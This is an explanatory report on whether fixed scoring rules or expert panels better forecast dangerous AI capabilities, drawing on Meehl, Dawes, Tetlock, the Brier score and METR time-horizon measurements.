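# Codified scoring rules versus expert panels for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

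## What are the two methods, and what are they asked to predict?

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help cause severe harm. The usual examples are breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons, and automating AI research. Governments and AI companies want to know roughly when such abilities will arrive, and there are two broad ways to forecast this. A codified rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that turns measured features of an AI system into a forecast or a classification. A structured panel is a group of experts whose estimates an organiser collects and combines by a set procedure.

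The contrast is much older than modern AI. In 1996, the psychologists Grove and Meehl distinguished between formal and informal methods of predicting human behaviour. A formal method uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table to reach a probability, while an informal method relies on an impression that a clinician forms "in the head". Codified rules are formal in this sense. Structured panels are harder to classify, because each member judges in the head but the organiser follows a set procedure. One long-established procedure is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on structured risk estimation, lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

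Nobody seems to have compared a frozen rule with a structured panel for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities. Much of the evidence for either method therefore comes from other fields, or from AI forecasts that don't concern dangerous capabilities.

### What a rule can measure

The simplest feature is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) grant that inputs like this are comparatively easy to observe and administer, but they call such inputs crude because the same amount of compute does not always produce the same capability and developers often keep the figures private.

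A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems, measures more directly what a model can do. But the best models often score near the top within months, and the benchmark then no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining many benchmarks into a capabilities index, which gives each model one score. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a model one unit more capable should score about 73 percent if the slope is 1. They fitted the values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI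 now uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take human experts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, keeps a running tracker called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines the horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes for the 50 percent rate. Sarma and colleagues report that by December 2025, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours.

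These features overlap. Ho and colleagues found that their index accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a rule that gave credit for both would partly count the same thing twice. They also forecast the index by trend extrapolation, which extends a line fitted to past data. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the forecast for October 2028 was around 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. This extrapolation is also a codified rule, and a very simple one, because its only input about the future is the date.

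### One question, put to a rule and to a panel

The rule below is invented, numbers included, and no regulator or company uses it. It awards a model points for three features.

| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | under 10²⁵ FLOP: 0 points | 10²⁵ to under 10²⁶: 1 point | 10²⁶ or more: 2 points |
| Score on a benchmark of hacking tasks | under 40%: 0 points | 40% to under 70%: 2 points | 70% or more: 4 points |
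| 50% time horizon on software tasks | under 1 hour: 0 points | 1 to under 8 hours: 1 point | 8 hours or more: 2 points |

The question is whether independent testers will show within twelve months that the model can carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish without human help. A total of 0 to 2 points means a 10 percent chance, 3 or 4 points 30 percent, and 5 or more 70 percent. At the threshold of 5 points, the rule triggers a full security review before release.

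Model K, also imaginary, was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (1 point), scores 62 percent on the hacking tasks (2 points), and has a time horizon of five hours (1 point). The total is 4, so the forecast is 30 percent and there is no review. Anyone with the three measurements will get the same result and can see exactly what would change it.

Time horizon measurements are imprecise. METR (2026) reports that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and are wider for the newest models. Model K's five-hour time horizon could therefore be anywhere from two and a half to ten hours. At ten hours, it would earn a second point for that feature, reach 5 in total, and go to review with a forecast of 70 percent. The rule also has to specify the kind of task, because METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the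 screen.

Suppose an organiser puts the same question to five experts, who answer 5, 40, 55, 60 and 65 percent. The panel's forecast is the median, or middle answer, which is 55 percent. The mean is only 45 percent because one answer is very low, but the median would still be 55 if that expert had said 50 instead of 5. Panellists can also consider things the rule leaves out, for instance that the testers gave Model K poor tools and its scores probably understate what it can do, though they may not use that freedom well.

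Panels are also slow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop record, describes formally collecting expert judgement as often costly and time-consuming, and notes that few people know both AI development and the relevant field of risk. A rule, once written, takes almost no time or money to apply to the next model.

The two methods can be stages of one process. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes calculating risk directly from capability as preferable but not feasible, because the links between the two are too complex. Instead, experts fill in a table by estimating the inputs to a risk model at each of several capability levels. A fixed rule can then assess a new AI system by looking up the values for its capability level. The values still depend on the experts' judgement, which becomes outdated over time.

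### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

This report uses "codified rule" for a rule that produces a forecast, because forecasting researchers use "scoring rule" to mean a measure of how accurate a probability turned out to be. Such a measure can be applied to any probability forecast, whether it came from a formula or a panel.

The best-known measure of this kind comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by predicting whatever would earn a good grade instead of what they believed. His score takes the probability given to each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, squares the differences and adds them up. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it stays dry,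 the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Many later writers count only one of the two squares, which halves the score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so a "Brier score of 0.2" is ambiguous unless the version is stated.

The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent and forecasts 70 percent will score 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If they forecast 100 percent instead, they will score 0 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.60.

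A score has to be compared with a baseline to be informative. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts had an average score of 0.19, while forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a separate check. In a longer series of 85 forecasts in the same paper, rain fell only about half the time when the forecast was 80 percent or higher, which is a common kind of overconfidence.

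For Model K, the rule gave 30 percent and the panel gave 55 percent. If testers demonstrate the attack, the rule scores 0.98 and the panel about 0.41. If they don't, the rule scores 0.18 and the panel about 0.61. Either result would be very weak evidence about which method is better, since a bad forecaster can score well on a single event. A fair comparison needs many questions with known answers, and the number available depends heavily on the topic.

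### Four things a forecast can be about

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because they are predicting different things. Forecasts of danger have the same problem, so it helps to distinguish four targets.

The easiest thing to predict is a benchmark score, such as the best model's score on a given set of hacking tasks by December. Testers publish such results often, so forecasters find out within months how they did and have hundreds of past scores to learn from.

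It is harder to establish whether a model can complete all the steps of a task resembling the real job. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 out of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 out of 10. Such tests provide some outcomes, though far fewer than benchmarks do. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

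Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before. Measuring it requires human participants, a comparison group and, for weapons, a harmless stand-in for the real task. Few outcomes are known for dangerous tasks, and people's impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In a METR trial of early-2025 coding tools, recounted by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date and the work was harmless, but the trial shows that such impressions can be wrong.

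The last thing to predict is harm in the world, the outcome people ultimately care about, but there is almost no data to learn from. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as N × P × h, which multiplies the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage per success. AI's contribution is the difference between that figure with AI and without it. For cybercrime, they start from a worldwide baseline of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their illustrative figure for the harm that AI adds is $67.9 billion, which rests largely on their own assumptions. Even if AI did add that much harm, the uncertainty about the baseline could hide the increase. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

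Track records are therefore longest for benchmark scores, the target that matters least. Even if a method has predicted those scores well, someone still has to argue that it can predict uplift or harm. The wording of safety policies makes this a practical problem. Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and laws increasingly require something similar. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on uplift and the additional harm expected from it. The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and two accurate forecasters could give opposite answers about whether it was "dangerous".

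### Who uses the forecasts, and what mistakes cost

Regulators need forecasts to decide which models to examine, and developers need them to have safeguards ready in time. Evaluators, the institutes and companies that test models, need them because a good test can take longer to build than the next model. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 assigns some of this work to developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models.

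A forecast that triggers action can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm about a capability that does not arrive. Sarma and colleagues list the harms of excessive precaution: compliance burdens that large firms bear more easily than start-ups, barriers to open-source development, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that is never started. These losses are diffuse, and no one can count the inventions that were never made. A forecast can also fail to warn of a dangerous capability that does arrive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a gap between when a capability emerges and when adequate safety measures are ready. The model may already be in use during that gap.

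Sarma and colleagues think that, for security policy, a missed warning is substantially worse than the cost of building testing facilities too early. They also caution that this reasoning, pushed far enough, can justify almost any amount of precaution. How likely a capability must be before acting is worthwhile depends on the ratio between the losses from a missed warning and a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of F, a missed warning causes a loss of W, and correct calls cause none. If the capability arrives with probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and not acting has one of p × W, so acting is better whenever p is above F / (F + W). If W is nine times F, the cut-off is 10 percent.

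Model K would then go to review based on the rule's own forecast of 30 percent, even though its score fell one point short of the rule's threshold. A 5-point threshold leaves a 30 percent chance unreviewed, which makes sense only if a missed warning is at most about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Forecasting skill cannot determine whether that ratio is right.

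## How have rules done against experts in other fields?

One forecast about Model K can't show whether rules or panels are better. Psychologists and doctors have had much more evidence, because there are many parole decisions, college grades and diagnoses to study, and the right answer usually becomes known eventually.

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 equally weighted factors, such as age and number of previous offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

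Rules have sometimes matched or beaten experts while using far less information. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus a personality inventory, other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

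The gap was much wider in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale combined 30 ratings, some quite impressionistic, using weights based on a reading of earlier research. Across all 343 patients, the scale predicted which of five outcomes would occur with about 81 percent accuracy, compared with about 45 percent for the hospital's psychiatrists. Hospital staff also judged the actual outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

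### Meehl's review and its successors

By 1954, there were about 20 such studies, which Meehl reviewed in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, he found that the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. He originally scored the exception for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie. The book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians and prompted many new comparisons.

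Grove later gathered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on topics including diagnosis, response to treatment, job performance, parole violations and bankruptcies. He took the median difference within each study and counted it as a clear win only if it was at least as large as the gap between a 50 percent and a 60 percent hit rate. By that standard, rules did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and 64 were ties. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 and found that rules had an average advantage of about 10 percent.

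Nearly half the studies are ties, so the conclusion depends heavily on how one interprets them. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should favour the rule because it is generally cheaper to use. That seems reasonable for AI too, given how slow panels are. But a study could count as a tie even if the rule or the experts did almost ten percentage points better, and Grove and Meehl admit that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary.

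The eight studies in which the experts beat the rule had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more than the experts. Experience and professional training made little difference to how well the experts did.

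Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at predictions in mental health. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years and calculated 92 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of the difference in accuracy between statistical methods and practitioners' judgment. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most stringent set of 48 effect sizes. The difference varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available. This result agrees with Grove's, but the two reviews aren't independent because they draw on much of the same literature.

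### Why medical rules did less well

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reached a much less favourable conclusion about rules. It examined 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors' judgement, drawn from 31 studies of 13 medical conditions. It used two measures rather than a single accuracy figure: the share of patients a method cleared as not having the disease, and the share of those cleared patients who did have it.

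The rules missed a similar share of cases as doctors in 36 comparisons, a smaller share in 2 and a larger share in 8. In 9 of the 36, the rule also cleared more patients, which would spare them further tests. In the 2 where the rule missed a smaller share, it also raised more false alarms, so no rule beat the doctors on both measures. Sanders and colleagues think this is probably because rules and doctors use different cut-offs for calling a patient positive.

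One of the studies they reviewed shows how this happens. It involved 607 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and 61 of them did. The Wells score, a rule that awards points for warning signs, competed with the doctors at two different cut-offs. Converted from percentages into approximate numbers of patients, the results were:

| Method | Counts as positive if | Embolisms missed, out of 61 | False alarms, out of 546 |
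|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | embolism is likelier than the alternative | 28 | 130 |
| Wells score, low cut-off | 2 points or more | 13 | 230 |
| Wells score, high cut-off | more than 4 points | 25 | 120 |

With the low cut-off, the rule would catch 15 more embolisms than the doctors' judgement but raise about 100 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if a missed embolism is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. With the high cut-off, and the same patients and scoring, the rule misses about as many embolisms and raises about as many false alarms as the doctors.

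The way the review counted results may also have hurt cautious rules. Of the patients cleared using the low cut-off, 4.0 percent had an embolism, compared with 6.3 percent of those cleared by the doctors' judgement. Sanders and colleagues treated these rates as similar, presumably because the study had too few embolisms for the difference to be statistically reliable. There were enough extra false alarms to count as a difference, so they recorded the rule as equally safe but less efficient, even though it missed fewer than half as many embolisms.

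A study of 587 children with sore throats gives a more extreme example. At one cut-off, a rule caught 99 percent of streptococcal infections but raised false alarms for about 95 percent of the uninfected children. At another, the same rule caught 18 percent of infections and raised false alarms for 3 percent of the uninfected children. Doctors caught 72 percent and raised false alarms for 40 percent. Either cut-off alone would give a badly distorted view of the rule.

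Cut-offs don't explain every difference, though. In a study of 1,038 possible embolism patients, a rule called the Revised Geneva Score caught 89 percent of embolisms and the doctors caught 90 percent, but the rule raised false alarms for 67 percent of the patients without one and the doctors for only 42 percent. A stricter cut-off would reduce the rule's false alarms but miss more embolisms, so the rule was worse than the doctors. Doctors also beat the Wells score for leg clots in a study of 206 patients, catching 81 percent to the rule's 54 percent with almost the same rate of false alarms. They had the result of a blood test that the score leaves out, which probably helped.

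The quality of these studies is another problem. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards, possibly knowing the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. But many doctors filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more accurate than usual.

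Doctors may also answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. In one study of 647 people with ankle injuries, doctors would have sent 62 percent home without an X-ray, while the Ottawa ankle rules would have avoided X-rays for only 24 percent. Both methods caught 98 percent of fractures. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray, so clearing someone carried no risk. In a randomised trial in France that Sanders and colleagues cite, doctors who made the real decision X-rayed 99.6 percent of patients, and using the rules reduced that to 79 percent. An expert asked for an opinion about a dangerous AI capability may also be bolder than one who has to approve a release.

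### Tetlock's political experts

Politics is a closer comparison to AI than medicine is, because each event has its own history and the outcome can take years to arrive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting project for almost 20 years, which he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question on a scale from 0 to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election.

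Tetlock also tested simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that these rules beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. These were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own recent values and those of related variables.

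Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common claim that this result proves experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, they write that experts struggled to outperform people from other fields or to beat extrapolation from base rates, the frequencies with which things had happened before. The topics were changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, which all recur often enough to have a useful base rate.

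Their newer study used questions that Tetlock had put to forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about rarer changes, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The nuclear finding is weak evidence that expertise can help with a slow-moving danger, because the samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think and the probability scale was flawed. It also leaves open whether a simple rule would have beaten both groups.

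### What the studies compared

These studies mostly compared a rule with individuals working alone. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an introduction to a set of essays on expert forecasting, notes that Tetlock's forecasters made their judgements in isolation and calls this "hardly the ideal forecasting method". Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, similarly note that Meehl's debate was about individual predictions and did not focus on combining many people's predictions. A rule that beats the typical expert by 10 percent might still lose to the average of twenty experts' predictions, and we can't tell from most of this literature whether it would.

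At least one comparison, *Prediction of persistent shoulder pain in general practice*, used the Delphi method. A panel of clinicians agreed on the factors that predict lasting pain, and the researchers built two models from the panel's advice. Both did worse than a model the researchers had derived statistically. The researchers warn against concluding that statistical scores are superior, partly because their existing dataset lacked the exact variables the panel had asked for. The panel also never forecast how any particular patient would do, so the study tested a statistical rule against rules based on expert advice, not against expert forecasts.

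The older studies also gave experts little chance to decline a question. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement on some cases while the rule had to predict them all, because the clinicians could have skipped the hardest ones. This made the comparison fairer, but a hit rate does not measure the value an expert may add by recognising an unfamiliar case and asking for more tests.

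Many organisations would let their experts see the rule's result, but only 5 of the 46 comparisons in the review by Sanders and colleagues tested this combination. All five compared it with the rule alone. In one of them, surgeons who had a score for appendicitis missed none of 256 cases, while the score alone missed about 10 percent. None of the studies compared doctors who had the rule with doctors who didn't, so the review can't show how much the rule helped them.

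### What carries over to rare, new hazards

Most of the outcomes in these studies were common. In the shoulder pain study, roughly half of the patients still had pain later. Even the rarest condition in the medical review, a spinal injury in the neck, affected 12 of 1,974 patients. The rule for that injury caught all 12, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate ran from 73 to 100 percent, so the researchers could not rule out that it would miss one injury in four.

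High overall accuracy can also be misleading when an event is rare. Suppose an event happens to 1 person in 1,000, and a rule catches 90 percent of events but raises false alarms for 10 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it will correctly flag 90 of the 100 who have the event and wrongly flag 9,990 others. It classifies 90 percent of people correctly, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. Suicide prediction has this problem. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites an earlier review of 17 models that classified people accurately overall but had "near zero" accuracy in predicting a future suicide. An expert with the same error rates would do no better, so this is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of rare events by either method.

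With a new hazard, there may also be no past cases. Mellers and colleagues contrast psychiatrists, who can draw on data from thousands of patients, with intelligence analysts trying to predict the effects of the Syrian civil war. The analysts can compare it with other civil wars, but those are few and differ greatly from one another. Forecasters of AI-enabled attacks face a similar problem, or a worse one if no comparable attack has happened yet.

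The literature therefore supports using a rule rather than a single expert when there are many past cases with known outcomes and the next case resembles them. Among AI forecasts, only those of benchmark scores come close to meeting these conditions. Few outcomes are known for uplift and harm, and 136 studies of patients, students and parolees can't make up for that shortage.

That doesn't make experts the better choice by default. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, a paper on combining human and computer forecasts, suggests that people may be more accurate after a shock or in a novel situation, because they can draw analogies and imagine alternatives. This is plausible, but the studies above hardly test it. Tetlock and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how fast the risk of a rare event accumulates. A formula can at least get that step right. If the chance of an event is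 f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 1 percent annual risk becomes about 22 percent over 25 years and 63 percent over a century.

It is also hard to tell who was right about rare events, because a single event could change the result of a comparison. Tetlock and colleagues rescored 25 years of their long-range forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

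Someone can still write a rule for a new hazard without outcome data. Burgess chose his factors from expert opinion and gave them equal weights, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. They needed outcome data only to find out whether their rules worked. Burgess could check his against 3,000 parolees, but someone writing a rule for biological uplift would have almost nothing to check it against.

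## When does a rule beat experts without a causal model, and when should experts overrule it?

Burgess's simple count of equally weighted factors predicted parole failure at least as well as the prison psychiatrists did, even though he had no theory of why people break parole. Crude rules like this can work because experts are much better at choosing which factors to consider than at combining them.

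The psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), illustrates this with a study of Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But an equation using the features they had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors knew what to look for but were worse than the equation at combining it.

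Experts combine information badly partly because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), observe that people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A formula removes this source of error because it always gives the same output for the same inputs, but it will still forecast badly if its features don't predict the outcome.

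### Equal weights

In a "proper" linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes, usually by regression. Dawes calls a model "improper" if the weights are chosen any other way, such as by intuition, by making them all equal, or at random. He and a colleague, Corrigan, compared these options using data from earlier studies. The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

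| Outcome and judges | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

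For the random weights, the researchers decided beforehand whether each feature should count for or against the outcome and randomized only the size of its weight. That was enough to beat the judges in every row. Equal weights did even better, and beat fitted weights in three of the four rows. Fitted weights won where there was most data, with 861 patients for 11 test scores, whereas the studies of grades had only 90 students for 10 features. The comparison with the admissions committee is shaky because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. None of the methods predicted very well. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about 23 percent of the variation in the outcome.

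Weights fitted to few cases predict badly because of a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error that would remain even with unlimited data, and variance is error that arises because the fitted weights depend on which cases are in the sample. Suppose two uncorrelated features predict an outcome, all three are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A rule that uses 0.5 for both gets each weight wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to its average squared error however many cases there are.

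Fitted weights are right on average but vary from sample to sample. The features explain 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of the outcome's variance, and the other 0.48 is noise. With n cases, each fitted weight has a variance of roughly 0.48/n, so the two together add about 0.96/n to the average squared error. With 12 cases that is 0.08, four times the penalty for equal weights. With 480 cases it is 0.002, a tenth of the penalty. The methods break even at 48 cases, or 24 per feature, which is not far from Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20. (The example flatters equal weights slightly, because it assumes that someone already knows 0.5 is the right average.)

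For AI-enabled harm, there are far fewer than 15 known outcomes per feature, so nobody can fit weights properly. A rule can still use equal weights, which Dawes recommends even when researchers can't measure the outcome, as long as they know which features matter and in which direction.

Features in different units first need to be standardised by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much models typically differ on it. Here is an invented example with Model K from earlier and a rival, Model L, which had more training compute but scored lower on the hacking tasks.

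| Feature | Average model | One standard deviation | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | a factor of 10 | 4 × 10²⁵: +0.6 | 10²⁶: +1.0 |
| Score on hacking tasks | 50% | 20 points | 62%: +0.6 | 40%: −0.5 |
| 50% time horizon | 2.5 hours | a factor of 4 | 5 hours: +0.5 | 2.5 hours: 0 |
| Average of the three | | | +0.57 | +0.17 |

Model K ranks as more dangerous. Doubling the weight on any one feature wouldn't change that, and Model L would overtake it only if compute counted for more than four times as much as each of the other features. People could therefore disagree quite a lot about the weights and still agree about which model to examine first. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", because weights near the best ones do almost as well. But the score only ranks the models, and someone would need past outcomes or a judgement call to turn +0.57 into a probability.

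### Replacing experts with models of themselves

The "model of the judges" column in Dawes's table shows a technique psychologists call bootstrapping. A researcher collects an expert's past judgements, fits an equation that predicts those judgements from the features, and uses the equation instead of the expert. The equation is never fitted to the real outcomes. It keeps the expert's usual way of weighing the evidence and removes the variation caused by tiredness, distraction or the previous case. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, 26 of the 29 psychologists predicted less accurately than the equations fitted to their own judgements.

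Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, so the judges' particular weights seem to have added little. The benefit of these models came mainly from using sensible features consistently.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 52 tasks from 35 studies, and the bootstrapping model predicted better than the person in 42 of them. On average, the model's correlation with the outcome was 0.07 higher. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may have been no gain for them. Correcting a subset of the tasks for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall gain to 0.23. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain.

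The formula they used also shows what an expert would need to do to beat their own model:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Here r is the expert's accuracy, Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, Rₛ is how consistently the expert follows their own implicit formula, and G is how closely that formula matches the best one. C measures whatever the expert gets right that neither formula captures. The model of the expert has an accuracy of G × Rₑ because it is perfectly consistent but lacks the insight that C measures.

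If G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8, the model's accuracy is 0.48, while that of an expert with no extra insight is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384. Extra insight adds C × 0.6 × 0.8, so the expert is more accurate than the model when C is above 0.2. Experts can therefore beat the model without being perfectly consistent, but they have to know something useful that it leaves out.

### Is the result true by definition?

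In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues that Meehl's finding follows almost automatically from how Meehl set up the comparison, which allowed only a few possible outcomes, used machine-readable data, and measured performance only on average.

Recht's proof sorts cases into groups with identical recorded data. Anyone who uses only those data has to give every case in a group the same forecast. Suppose ten AI models have identical features and three of them turn out to be able to carry out the simulated attack. If we count only one of the two squares in the Brier score, a forecast of p for all ten has an average score of 0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.3)². The best forecast is therefore 30 percent, the rate at which the event happened in the group. An expert who forecasts either 10 or 50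 percent at random, with equal probability, also averages 30 percent, but the inconsistency makes the expected score 0.04 worse, at 0.25.

By the same reasoning, the best forecast under any measure of accuracy is some function of the group's outcome rate, which makes it a statistical rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

This explains a lot, but it shows only that some rule is unbeatable on these terms, and nobody can be sure which one until the outcomes are known. A rule written in advance has to estimate the rates from past cases, so it will do well only if there are enough past cases and the new ones are similar. Recht accepts this, and adds that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the statistician has anything to go on.

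Dangerous capabilities meet these conditions only in part. A careful organiser can usually write a question with few possible outcomes, such as whether a model will complete a particular simulated attack within a year. This is harder for harm, because some of the most important questions are open-ended, such as what new kind of attack might become possible. Meehl thought expert judgement was indispensable for open-ended questions.

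The data are partly machine-readable. Compute, benchmark scores and time horizons are already numbers, but a person would first have to record how hard the testers tried or whether a model seemed to be holding back. That can still fit Recht's argument, since Wittman's electroshock scale also depended on impressionistic ratings.

Judging performance on average makes sense for a regulator that applies one policy to many models, and the measure can count a missed warning as nine times as bad as a false alarm. But there may be only a handful of relevant models a year, and one catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the average. The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is the most doubtful, because developers keep changing how they build models.

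### Correlation is enough until something changes

We can use a feature to predict an outcome without knowing why the two go together. One of Dawes's examples is a rule that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Only 2 of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. A stranger could use this to guess which couples were happy. But persuading an unhappy couple to argue less might not make them happy, because the unhappiness may be causing the arguments.

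Data from watching couples give the probability that a couple is happy given that they argue little, which is what a forecaster needs to predict happiness. Someone planning an intervention needs to know how likely the couple would be to be happy if someone stopped the arguments. That probability can be very different, and observational data alone don't give it.

Training compute raises the same problem. Models trained with more compute may be more dangerous partly because compute improves them, and partly because the companies that can afford it also have the best researchers and data. A forecaster can ignore the difference, but it matters to a government considering a limit on compute. The limit would leave the researchers and data in place, so the capability might fall by much less than you would predict from the correlation.

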